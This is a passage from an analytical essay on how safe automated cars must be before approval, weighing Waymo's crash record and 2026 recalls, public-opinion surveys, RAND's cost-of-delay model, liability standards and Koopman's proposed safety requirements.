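None of the central estimates reaches the 97% reduction needed to match the safest 1% of drivers. The interval for serious injuries extends beyond 97%, so Waymo's cars might be that safe, but three crashes are far too few to show it. To show it, the fleet would have to reach about 1.1 billion total miles without another serious crash.

### Freeways and recalls

Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, because the company considers its freeway mileage too low for a comparison. Judging its freeway driving against the human crash rate on surface streets would make it look too good. Scanlon and colleagues found that human drivers have 1.7 to 2.8 times as many injury crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways, depending on the city.

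On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, and another incident had involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280 (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city.

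In June Waymo had already recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that sometimes failed to recognize the zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. At least eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo then updated the software, but three more cars entered closed lanes within days.

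On November 19, Waymo issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for the closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other was for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

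According to Waymo, the cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents. A crash rate therefore wouldn't include these incidents, although people may have been working in those lanes. A competent and careful driver doesn't drive through a construction closure, so the cars fell short of that legal standard, even though their crash rate in cities may be lower than a careful person's.

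The confidence intervals also apply to future driving only if it resembles past driving. Waymo combines results from many software versions, which gives it enough miles to measure rare crashes but can hide a fault in the latest version. New roads and weather also bring new problems. In May 2026 Waymo reported another defect, in which its cars could slow for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

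A recall may not fix the problem. Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 concerned cars that sometimes stopped for a bus but set off again too soon, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the recall's software update had worked. Most of the violations it was examining happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

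## How safe the public says automated cars must be

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than the average driver, but most Americans say they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. Several researchers have asked people how safe such a car would have to be. The answers range from slightly safer than the respondent's own driving to a hundred times safer than today's traffic, depending largely on the question.

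### Safer than me, or as safe as the best

Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, asked American drivers how safely they drove and how safe an automated car would have to be for them to ride in one, buy one if cost and everything else were equal, or allow such cars on public roads. For all three, most people wanted the car to be safer than they believed they were.

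Goodall reports a survey by Nees of 504 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. 81% of them rated themselves safer than the median driver, and the typical respondent claimed to be at the 74th percentile, meaning safer than 74% of drivers. The typical respondent wanted automated cars to rank 8.7 percentile points above their own rating before being allowed on public roads. About a third would accept a car no safer than themselves, while many wanted one between the 95th and 99th percentiles.

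People who chose the highest ranks may have wanted a car as safe as the best human drivers, however they rated themselves. Goodall gives the example of drivers who are actually at the 40th percentile, think they are at the 70th, and ask for a car at the 90th. They might want a car at the 90th percentile, or they might want one 20 points better than themselves, which would be at the 60th. In the gamma model with k at 1.40, a car at the 60th percentile has 40% fewer crashes than the average driver, and one at the 90th has 82% fewer.

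### How many drivers can be better than average

The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* points out that most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is only 10% safer than average may not appeal to them.

Many people who say they drive more safely than the mean could be right, since the share of drivers who do is about 61% in the gamma model and 93% in the two-class curve. If 81% of people said so, that alone wouldn't prove any of them wrong.

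But Nees's respondents compared themselves with the median driver, and no more than half of drivers can be safer than the median, however skewed the distribution is. If the respondents were typical of all drivers, at least 31% of them were wrong about which half they were in.

People also overestimate how much safer they are than the average driver. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked a nationally representative sample of 1,745 Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. The median answer was 66%. In the gamma model, the median driver has 23% fewer crashes than average, and only about 22% of drivers have at least 66% fewer.

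The question partly encourages high answers, because a careful driver would also be hit less often if everyone else drove as carefully. Some respondents may also have been thinking of how they drive when paying attention. Neither explanation applies as easily to a second national survey, in which 896 people ranked themselves against other drivers and the median answer was the 76th percentile.

Drivers rarely get evidence that would correct this belief, because most of them, safe or not, go years without a reported crash.

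### What happened when researchers corrected the belief

In both national surveys, Shariff and colleagues asked half of the respondents how safe an automated car would have to be before they would ride in it, and asked the other half the same about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Only 11% said they would ride in an automated car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

People who rated themselves as safer drivers also demanded safer automated cars. In the first survey, those who rated themselves above a given safety level had less than a quarter of everyone else's odds of accepting an automated car at that level. Some people may choose high numbers for every question, so this doesn't prove that high self-ratings cause high demands.

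Shariff and colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,925 people in May 2018, about two months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. They told half of the participants that people tend to overrate themselves, and gave driving as an example. This lowered the average self-rating from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. It also lowered the safety that people demanded of human drivers, but had no statistically significant effect on what they demanded of automated cars. Overall, participants on average wanted automated cars to be at the 79th percentile for safety and human drivers at the 68th.

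Overconfidence therefore seems to explain little of the demand for very safe automated cars. People may hold machines to a fixed standard, however well they think they drive themselves. But the experiment tested only one short message, and participants who read it still rated themselves well above the median. Shariff and colleagues attribute the higher demands on automated cars to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person.

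The wording of the second national survey was also confusing. In its examples, a car that was "50% safer" halved the risk of death, but respondents had to answer with the percentage of drivers the car must be safer than. In the gamma model, a car with half the average risk is safer than 67% of drivers, so two people who wanted the same level of safety could have answered 50 and 67.

### Acceptable deaths in China and South Korea

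Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked about death rates instead of ranks. They surveyed 499 people in Tianjin, China, 239 about human-driven vehicles and 260 about automated ones. Each person responded to a series of risks, from one road death a year per 1,000 people to one per 10 million, with "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept".

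The researchers compared the two groups in four steps:

1. For each death rate, they calculated the share of people who chose "easy to accept" or "fully accept".
2. They fitted a line to each group's answers, with the share falling as the logarithm of the death rate rose.
3. They used the lines to find the death rate that a given share of people, such as half, would accept for each kind of vehicle.
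4. They divided the rate for human-driven vehicles by the rate for automated ones.

Half of the respondents would accept 2.1 deaths a year per million people from human-driven vehicles, but only 0.5 from automated ones, a ratio of about 4. The ratio averaged 4.7 across the different shares of respondents accepting the risk. Liu, Yang and Xu concluded that automated vehicles would be "tolerable" if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. They would be "broadly acceptable" if they were about a hundred times safer than current traffic, a level Insurance Journal (2018) compares to the safety of rail and commercial aviation.

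These levels are hard to apply to real traffic. China had about 188 road deaths a year per million people, roughly 90 times what half of the respondents would accept from human drivers. A law based on their answers would also ban ordinary driving. The four-to-five ratio compares two levels of risk that people said they would accept, both far below the risk they already live with.

Goodall also found an error where the survey expressed risk per distance traveled. The survey gave the American rate as 1.7 deaths per billion vehicle-kilometers, about a quarter of the real rate. Half of the respondents would accept 0.028 deaths per 100 million miles from automated cars, which is 98% below the real American rate but only 90% below the rate in the survey. The error probably matters less for the ratio of accepted risks between the two kinds of vehicle, since both groups saw the same figure.

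In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and got a ratio of 5.5 for deaths. The ratios were lower for injuries (4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China) and property damage (3.5 in both countries).

They also asked young South Koreans, mostly students, how willing they would be to take a taxi, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was about 6 for a human driver of average safety and 4.6 for an equally safe automated taxi. For an automated taxi five times as safe, it was 5.6, close enough to the human driver's score that the difference could be due to chance. This fits the earlier ratio but doesn't confirm it, because the researchers tested nothing between equally safe and five times as safe, and a taxi twice as safe might have scored as well.

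When the two taxis were equally safe, people found the automated one's risk less acceptable. Their lower trust in it statistically accounted for this difference, but their greater fear of it did not. Some respondents may not have believed the automated taxi was as safe as they were told. If so, they might ask for a large safety margin to allow for exaggerated claims, and better evidence could reassure them as much as a lower crash rate.

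### The demands compared with Waymo's record

The table shows each safety demand as a reduction from today's average. The rows based on ranks are only illustrative because they use the gamma model with k = 1.40.

| Demand | Reduction required |
|---|---|
| Shariff and colleagues, average demand in the experiment (79th percentile) | 67% |
| Nees, typical respondent (about the 83rd percentile) | 72% |
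| Liu and colleagues, "tolerable" | 75–80% |
| Nees, respondents who chose the 95th to 99th percentile | 90–97% |
| Liu and colleagues, "broadly acceptable" | 99% |

Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, which seems to meet the typical demand in both American studies. It would also meet the "tolerable" level if deaths had fallen as much as injury crashes, but nobody has yet shown that they have. The 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes that IIHS found would only just meet the lowest demand in the table.

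### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

Public trust in self-driving cars remains low. In a 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring association, 13% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving car enough to ride in it, up from 9% a year earlier, and about six in ten were afraid to (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). The survey covered 888 adults (Kelley Blue Book, *Survey*), so chance alone could produce an increase almost as large.

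Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found that American drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis and privately owned automated cars over that period, but more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. The drivers' most common concern about automated vehicles was a malfunction.

Other recent polls are mixed. Americans may be warming to self-driving cars, although many still don't want to give up the wheel, as Broderick (2026) reports in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. Texans support the idea but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from companies (Ardary (2026), in *Poll*). Britons were the most wary in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Most Londoners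 feel uncomfortable too, but they tend to believe the cars will one day be as safe as human-driven ones, according to YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?*

Frustration with human drivers might increase support for automated ones. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 49% of Americans thought people in their area were driving less safely than five years earlier. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, tested this idea with Pew data on 5,410 adults. Their measure of concern combined ratings of six local problems, including speeding and phone use, so it shows how bad people think driving is now, not whether they think it has become worse.

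Concern about local driving had two tiny, opposite effects on how people rated AI driving compared with human driving. Among people with similar attitudes to AI in general, each extra unit of concern went with a rating 0.037 points higher on a four-point scale. But more concerned people also tended to be warier of AI in general, which lowered their rating by 0.025 points. The total effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

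Even the small positive effect may have little to do with roads, since Rafe and Das found a larger effect when they asked about AI writing news stories. The data also come from a single survey, so they can't show that concern about local driving caused either effect.

### What people do when rides are available

Surveys like these measure stated preferences, which are what people say they would accept. These can differ widely from revealed preferences, which are what people choose in practice. The Tianjin respondents, for example, rejected risks far lower than those on local roads.

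Researchers can now study people's real choices about driverless taxis, but the evidence is still limited. A survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May 2026 found that 5% had recently used a driverless ride service and that most doubted its safety (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026)). The other 95% did not necessarily refuse a ride, since many people rarely take taxis of any kind.

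YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 even as more of them considered using it.

Interviews with robotaxi users in China suggest that people try a ride mainly because of low prices, recommendations from friends and curiosity, not crash rates (*A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi*, 2026). One passenger paid seven or eight yuan for a trip that might have cost 30 in an ordinary taxi.

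Cai and Wang (2025), in *From Trial to Deployment*, surveyed 336 people who had used Baidu's driverless taxis in Wuhan, and noted that few earlier studies had looked at actual users. The factors they identified included trust, cost and the service's performance, but a survey of users can't show why other people stayed away.

Slotkin notes that confidence in the technology is much higher among people who have ridden in a driverless car than among those who haven't. Riding may build trust, or people who already trust the cars may be more willing to ride. Asking the same people before and after their first ride would help separate the two explanations.

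People's choices, or revealed preferences, could also support a much lower bar than their survey answers do. Liu and colleagues describe an approach from 1969 that treats a new technology's risk as acceptable if it is no higher than that of existing technologies with similar benefits. Automated cars would only have to match human drivers to pass that test. But people may keep driving because they have no good alternative, not because they find the risk acceptable. And someone's choice to take a driverless taxi doesn't show whether pedestrians and other drivers accept the risk.

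### Should these demands set the legal bar?

Slotkin argues that the public's double standard leads to more deaths, but doesn't expect safety data alone to end it. In one example, some Waymo cars stopped at dark intersections during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 while waiting for remote staff to confirm that they could proceed. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 such intersections, and nobody was hurt, but some safety experts called the incident a warning.

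Some of that criticism was rational, since a stopped car can block a road even if it hits nobody. Slotkin proposes treating feeling safe as part of the safety problem, requiring every company to report its crashes per mile by location, and having regulators check the data. Shariff and colleagues also say policymakers need to understand the public's biases, but warn against adopting them.

Liu and colleagues take the public's demands more seriously. They argue that a law allowing automated cars only as safe as human drivers would erode support among people already skeptical. The resulting crashes could then provoke a strong reaction and put more people off the technology. In ASIS International's *Risks of the New Ride*, Liu says regulators and the industry pay too little attention to what the public wants.

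Such a backlash has happened before. Slotkin describes a 1974 American rule that new cars must not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned it within a year. But that rule annoyed people every time they drove, while permitting automated cars doesn't oblige anyone to ride in them.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that requiring cars to be four or five times as safe could lead to more deaths and limit the driving experience needed to improve them. They suggest a compromise instead of turning their figures directly into law.

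The surveys are a poor basis for a specific legal crash rate. The reduction respondents required ranges from 67% to 99% depending on the question, and most questions were about riding in an automated car or accepting its risk in general. Of the American surveys, only Nees's asked about allowing automated cars on public roads. A person could refuse to ride in one and still be happy for others to ride in them.

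A stricter legal safety standard might not win much trust, because Waymo already appears to be as safe as the typical American demands and most Americans are still afraid of automated cars. Many of them have probably never seen Waymo's crash figures, or don't believe them. Independent checks on those figures would address that distrust more directly, and a government could require them whatever standard it sets.

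## Arguments for and against a bar above the average

The main argument for setting the bar at the average driver is that it would reduce total harm, because people keep dying in crashes while a safer system waits for approval. Arguments for a higher bar involve other concerns, such as which drivers the cars replace, who bears the remaining risk, and whether a machine deserves credit for driving better than a drunk person. These arguments don't all support the same bar, and some support rules unrelated to crash rates.

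### The cost of waiting

The best-known estimate of the lives lost by waiting for safer automated cars comes from RAND. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates yearly road deaths with and without automated cars. The results depend on the user's assumptions, such as how quickly people adopt the cars, how safe the cars are at launch, how fast they improve and how much extra driving they cause.

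Their companion report, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), uses the model to compare a policy of allowing cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the 10% policy saved more lives in nearly all the conditions the researchers explored in the short term, and in all of them in the long term.

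RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives an example from the 500 futures that Kalra and Groves examined:

| | Allow at 10% safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars do 80% of all driving | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The slightly safer cars save few lives at first. In a year when D people would die without automated cars,

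lives saved = D × s × q

where s is the automated cars' share of all driving and q is their reduction in deaths per mile. If D is 40,000, cars that do 1% of the driving and are 10% safer save 40 lives. Cars that do 80% of the driving and are 90% safer save 28,800.

A simplified version of RAND's example shows that the low bar saves more lives mainly because adoption starts 20 years earlier. It assumes that D stays at 40,000 and that adoption and safety rise in straight lines between RAND's dates. Launching in 2020 then saves about 840,000 lives by 2070, and launching in 2040 saves about 432,000, a ratio close to RAND's. Only 57,000 of the 840,000 lives are saved in the years before 2035, when the cars are still less than 90% safer.

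Brad Ideas' *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* explains why an early start matters so much. If the number of automated cars doubles every year, launching a year later delays full adoption by about a year. The delay could therefore lead to tens of thousands of deaths that a year of full adoption would have prevented, not just the few dozen that the first cars would have prevented.

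RAND's example also assumes that cars improve faster when more people use them, so a strict rule delays the 90% safer car by five years. If the rule delayed the launch only until 2035, and adoption then took 30 years, the simplified model would give 576,000 lives saved instead of 432,000.

The dates now look far too early. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) notes that the automation in private cars still needs an attentive driver. Waymo's driverless miles up to June 2026 total less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. The United States has never had a strict federal crash-rate bar, so such a bar can't explain the delay.

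Waymo's record also weakens the assumption about learning. Its cars had about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after only 57 million miles, long before mass adoption. Requiring 75% fewer injury crashes than human drivers probably wouldn't have delayed Waymo much, although it could still keep out a competitor whose cars were only 20% safer. Wider use may matter more for learning to handle snow, freeways and unfamiliar cities.

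Even cars that are 10% safer per mile could increase total harm if people travel more. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, cite an estimate that older people, people with disabilities and people without licenses could add up to 14% to total driving. With 14% more driving, crashes would rise by about 3% if all cars were automated and 10% safer (1.14 × 0.90 = 1.026). The cars would have to be just over 12% safer to keep crashes from rising. However, the extra trips would benefit the people who took them.

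Kalra told RAND that the bar should probably be somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, and that a backlash over one crash could halt the industry.

Cruise is the closest real case. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) reports that its car dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, that the company paid a settlement of about $10 million, and that California regulators fined it after concluding that it had been less than truthful. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024. But Waymo kept expanding, and the regulators' complaint was partly about honesty, which requiring a lower crash rate would not have addressed.

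The argument from total harm could even support a bar below the average. RAND's *When Will We Know Self-Driving Cars Are Safe?* (2016) describes how early use could save more lives overall, despite additional crashes at first, if it makes the cars improve quickly. Koopman and Widen object that this endangers today's road users for the benefit of future ones, and that the benefit may never arrive. This risk is especially hard to justify now that one company's cars have become much safer than the average driver with a small fleet.

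### Which drivers the cars replace

As the ten invented drivers showed, the effect on total harm depends on who switches. The gamma model gives a more realistic estimate. Take k = 1.40, set the average risk to 1, and assume that everyone drives equally far. For drivers with a risk below r,

their share of crashes = their share of drivers − (kr)^k × e^(−kr) / Γ(k+1)

The calculation for the safer half of drivers goes as follows:

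1. The median driver's risk is 0.775, so kr = 1.40 × 0.775 = 1.084.
2. The last term is 1.084^1.40 × e^(−1.084) / Γ(2.40) = 1.120 × 0.338 / 1.242 = 0.305.
3. The safer half of drivers therefore have 0.5 − 0.305 = 19.5% of all crashes, and the riskier half have the other 80.5%.
4. Automated cars that are exactly as safe as the average and do half the driving have 50% of the original number of crashes.
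5. If only the safer half switch, the total is 50 + 80.5 = 130.5% of the original. If only the riskier half switch, it is 19.5 + 50 = 69.5%.

A car that exactly matches the average driver could therefore raise or cut crashes by about 30%, depending on who uses it. The change is 33% if k is 1.1 and 29% if k is 1.6. The table shows the same calculation for safer cars.

| Bar the car just meets | Only the safer half switch | A random half switch | Only the riskier half switch |
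|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 30% more crashes | No change | 30% fewer |
| 33% better (Goodall's model driver) | 14% more | 17% fewer | 47% fewer |
| Twice as safe | 5% more | 25% fewer | 55% fewer |
| Edge of the safest tenth | 11% fewer | 41% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Ten times safer | 15% fewer | 45% fewer | 75% fewer |

If only the safer half of drivers switched to automated cars, the cars would have to be 61% safer than the average driver to keep the total number of crashes from rising. A regulator who wants to rule out an increase, but doesn't know who will switch, therefore has a reason to set the bar at around 60% safer than average.

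It is unclear which drivers will switch first. Cautious people may be the most attracted to a car sold as safe, while people who enjoy driving fast may keep driving themselves. But people often switch for single trips, and someone who takes a driverless taxi home from a bar may be replacing some of their most dangerous driving, even if they drive carefully the rest of the week. Waymo's crash figures can't resolve this question because they don't show how its passengers would otherwise have traveled.

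### Careful drivers and people outside the car

In the gamma model, 61% of drivers are safer than average, and as a group they have about half the average risk. If they switched to cars that were only as safe as the average driver, their crashes would roughly double.

Sparrow and Howard describe this as a conflict between utilitarian and Kantian ethics. A utilitarian would consider the total harm and allow the car once it is safer than the average driver. A Kantian, who holds that nobody should treat a person merely as a means to other people's benefit, might object to encouraging careful people to accept more danger so that others can be safer. On that view, the car should be safer than most drivers, or perhaps safer than the best one.

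In reply, Sparrow and Howard expect companies to close the gap between the average driver and the best one quickly, because the remaining improvement is only a matter of degree. They also think governments should take a utilitarian approach to public health, because waiting for cars to meet the best driver's standard would risk many lives to protect a few.

Waymo's experience only partly supports the first reply. Its cars were much safer than the average driver early on, but their reduction in injury crashes has hardly grown since, and better driving can't prevent every crash that other people cause.

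Another, simpler answer to the Kantian objection is that careful people can keep driving. For their safety, companies have a duty to publish honest crash figures, so that nobody switches to an automated car in the false belief that it will protect them. But the safety of careful drivers gives the government a reason to set a very high bar only if the government makes people switch, or if human-driven cars become so expensive that people have little choice.

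Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers don't get to choose the automated cars around them. RAND acknowledges that letting consumers choose their own cars may not comfort people who must share the road with them. Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?* quotes psychologist Azim Shariff asking what would happen if an automated car killed a four-year-old riding in her mother's car.

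Pedestrians' lack of choice doesn't by itself mean that automated cars must be as safe as the safest human drivers. Pedestrians can't choose who is driving the next car either, so the danger they face from a random car is the average for all the cars on that street. If automated cars replace typical drivers and pose less than that average danger, pedestrians are safer than before.

Total deaths can fall while pedestrian deaths rise, so pedestrians need a comparison of the risk to them. Koopman and Widen cite a 2020 European Commission ethics report which recommended that no category of road user should face more risk, even if the total falls. This argument supports a separate bar for harm to people outside the car, but that bar could still be the human average.

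### Illegal driving and the courts

Goodall argues that introducing a car that only matches the average driver would be irresponsible, because the average includes illegal driving. He suggests that a car meant to drive like a law-abiding person should have at least the model driver's 33% advantage over the average.

Goodall also considers the reply that society seems to accept some of the danger from this behavior. Speed limiters and alcohol locks could prevent much of it, but the United States does not require them in all new cars. He answers that governments still enforce the laws against the behavior.

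The two sides are partly answering different questions. The average should include drunk drivers when the question is how many people will get hurt, because an automated car that takes a drunk person home can prevent a crash. But if the question is whether the car drives acceptably, drunk drivers should be left out, because a company could hardly defend its car for running a red light by pointing out that drunk people do it too.

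Courts mostly compare a driver with an ordinary driver rather than the safest one. A driver is negligent if they take less care than an ordinary prudent person would in the same circumstances. In *Winning the Imitation Game*, Widen and Koopman (2023) propose a legal category called the "computer driver", which would let states keep their role in assigning liability when software replaces a person. In a later paper, they explain that the manufacturer would be responsible for anything the computer driver did that would be negligent in a human.

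They imagine a car running a red light and killing a pedestrian while its owner sleeps in a reclined seat. If a person had been driving, breaking the traffic law would normally be enough to establish negligence. A good record elsewhere would not excuse the driver, since someone who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide".

Fault is less clear in another example, which is based on a real robotaxi crash. An automated car turned across the path of a speeding vehicle because it predicted that the vehicle would turn too, as the lane markings required. When the other driver went straight, the automated car stopped in that driver's lane and they collided. The other driver may have been more at fault, but a prudent person would have waited. Koopman and Widen want automated cars to beat human drivers both on crashes they cause and on all crashes, so that companies can't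 discount crashes their cars could have prevented.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, uses existing law to derive a different standard. According to NYU Law's *Rules of the Road*, a manufacturer may avoid liability if fleet data show that its cars are at least twice as safe as conventional ones. Geistfeld reasons that the same operating system drives every car in the fleet, so the fleet's record is the best evidence of whether the design is reasonably safe. The manufacturer would also have to warn buyers about the remaining risk and would still be liable for malfunctions.

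The two approaches may give the same result for the red light, because a car that runs one has probably malfunctioned. They differ when a system works as designed but shows poor judgment. If a Waymo car drives past a school at 17 mph and hits a child, the result under Geistfeld's test depends mainly on the fleet's record, while under Widen and Koopman's it depends on whether a prudent person would have slowed down.

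Geistfeld's test is easier to apply and gives companies more certainty, but it could leave a victim uncompensated when the car drove worse than an ordinary person would have. Widen and Koopman's test protects that victim, but a company can't know in advance what a court will consider prudent. Both tests determine who pays after a crash, so a government could adopt either one without making it the condition for a permit.

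### When human driving needs defending

Sparrow and Howard argue that selling automated cars is wrong while the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, but that once the cars pose less risk to others, human driving needs a justification. At that point, they argue, human drivers become "the moral equivalent of drunk robots", because anyone who takes the wheel imposes avoidable danger on everyone nearby.

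Some writers compare human driving, once automated cars are safer, with drunk driving and smoking near other people. The public accepts some danger from cars because people need to travel, but resents danger that travel doesn't require. If a machine can make the same trip more safely, only the driver's enjoyment can justify the extra danger of human driving.

Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to push the law in this direction. An injured person might sue a driver for switching off a safer automated system, or sue a manufacturer for providing a steering wheel at all. Sparrow and Howard doubt that governments could ban human driving outright. They think it more likely that new cars will have no manual controls, or that drivers of automated cars won't be allowed to take over on public roads.

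One objection is that governments have not made speed limiters compulsory, which would also save lives. Sparrow and Howard reply that a limiter takes something away from drivers, whereas automation frees them from a chore, so people will have less sympathy for anyone who refuses automation.

The differences between drivers are a bigger problem for the argument. If a car has 82% fewer crashes than average, about 10% of drivers in the gamma model are still safer than it is. Banning these people from driving would increase the danger to others. The government couldn't simply exempt them, because crash records don't show who they are. It could still argue that a ban would reduce total harm, but the Kantian objection is to that utilitarian trade-off.

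The argument therefore supports a much higher bar for requiring automated cars than for permitting them. It also applies to the choice between automated systems. If one company sells a system ten times safer than human drivers, another company that runs one only twice as safe as human drivers is also imposing avoidable danger, unless the better system costs much more or can't make the same trips.

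### Why one crash rate may not be enough

Philip Koopman accepts the average as a minimum but thinks it leaves out too much. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, he imagines a city where every car drives as well as an 18-year-old. The cars react quickly but miss subtle signs of danger. No single fault stands out, so a regulator has nothing to recall, yet the city becomes more dangerous. American drivers aged 16 to 19 have about two and a half times the average rate of police-reported crashes.

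This example shows why recalls can't replace a comparison with human drivers. But a fleet that drove like 18-year-olds would fail the average-driver bar too, so the example doesn't support a higher one.

Koopman's other examples challenge a bar based on total harm. In one, automated cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone who dies is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. In another, robotaxi passengers never die but pedestrian deaths triple. Tripling the 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022 would give about 22,600, still far fewer than all road deaths today.

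Koopman says he doesn't expect the school-crosswalk outcome. But milder versions are possible, because machines fail differently from people. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* quotes the law professor Matthew Wansley, who expects automated vehicles to make errors that human drivers would not.

Raising the overall bar doesn't reliably solve this problem. If total deaths had to fall by 90%, the 4,000 that remained could still all be children in crosswalks. Koopman instead proposes separate requirements, and a car would have to meet every one:

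| Requirement | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Cause no more harm than comparable human-driven vehicles |
| Defensive driving | Avoid crashes about as well as a competent commercial driver |
| No risk transfer | Not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group |
| No unreasonable risk | Have no unresolved defect that would lead to a recall |
| Road rules | Obey them unless a reasonable driver would have good reason not to |
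| No negligence | Not do anything that could cost a person their license |
| Industry standards | Follow the relevant safety and security standards |
| Transport system | Not raise total harm by adding traffic or replacing safer public transport |

Koopman's requirements are thresholds, so a car that fails one can't make up for it by doing well on another. Once a car meets them all, he sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect. He therefore doesn't require a car to cause less total harm than the average driver does, and his stricter requirements concern how the car behaves and who gets hurt.

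Waymo's case shows why the list is hard to apply strictly. Its cars do very well on injury crashes, but in November 2026 they had an unresolved defect involving closed freeway lanes. If failing one requirement meant a ban from all roads, people might drive many of those miles instead and, by Waymo's figures, have about three more injury crashes per million miles. California barred the cars only from freeways. Restricting a car only where it fails enforces the requirement and keeps the safety benefits elsewhere.

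The defensive driving requirement is the hardest to define. Changing Lanes sympathizes with holding automated cars to the standard of a professional driver but lists several problems. Professionals disagree about how cautious to be, so after any crash someone can claim that a better driver would have slowed down. Companies might then avoid busy streets, where any crash would be hard to defend. And if a stricter standard keeps automated cars from driving some miles, someone drunk or exhausted might drive them instead.

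That last argument is too broad, as Changing Lanes acknowledges, because it would justify any car that is safer than the average driver, however badly it drives around children. The proposed compromise is to set clear rules in advance for places where the danger is obvious, such as school zones and construction sites. Elsewhere, companies would have to disclose what their cars perceived before a crash, and regulators would not treat the crash itself as proof of fault.

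### A margin for uncertainty

Koopman has also argued for a much larger margin. *The case for AVs being 10 to 100 times safer* (Safe Autonomy, 2023), an excerpt from his book, compares this margin to the safety factors engineers use to make a structure stronger than its expected load requires. A company can't measure its cars' death rate before launch, and its prediction may be too optimistic. Human crash rates also vary by place, road and vehicle, and each publicized crash damages trust.

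Koopman proposes that designers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, but doesn't ask companies to prove they have achieved this. Designers could easily overestimate the car's safety by a factor of 10. The remaining factor of 10 allows for bad luck and for the public's high expectations.

Kalra objected in Science News that reaching such a margin could take a long time and lead to more deaths. Her team estimated that allowing automated cars on the road when they are 10% safer than the average driver could save some 500,000 more lives between 2020 and 2050 than waiting for them to meet much higher standards. Koopman replied that 10% leaves too little room for error.

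A margin for uncertainty doesn't have to be permanent, because some of the uncertainty shrinks as the cars drive more. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a fleet is safer than the average driver. The fleet's allowed number of crashes depends on how many human drivers would have had over the same distance:

| Crashes expected from human drivers | Most the fleet may have | Reduction the fleet must show |
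|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 4 | 60% |
| 100 | 83 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 947 | 5% |

A new fleet has to look much safer than average to show that it is safer, because it has little data, while a fleet with a long record needs only a small advantage. The regulator can therefore keep the bar at the average and require strong evidence, without deciding whether cars must be 10 or 100 times safer.

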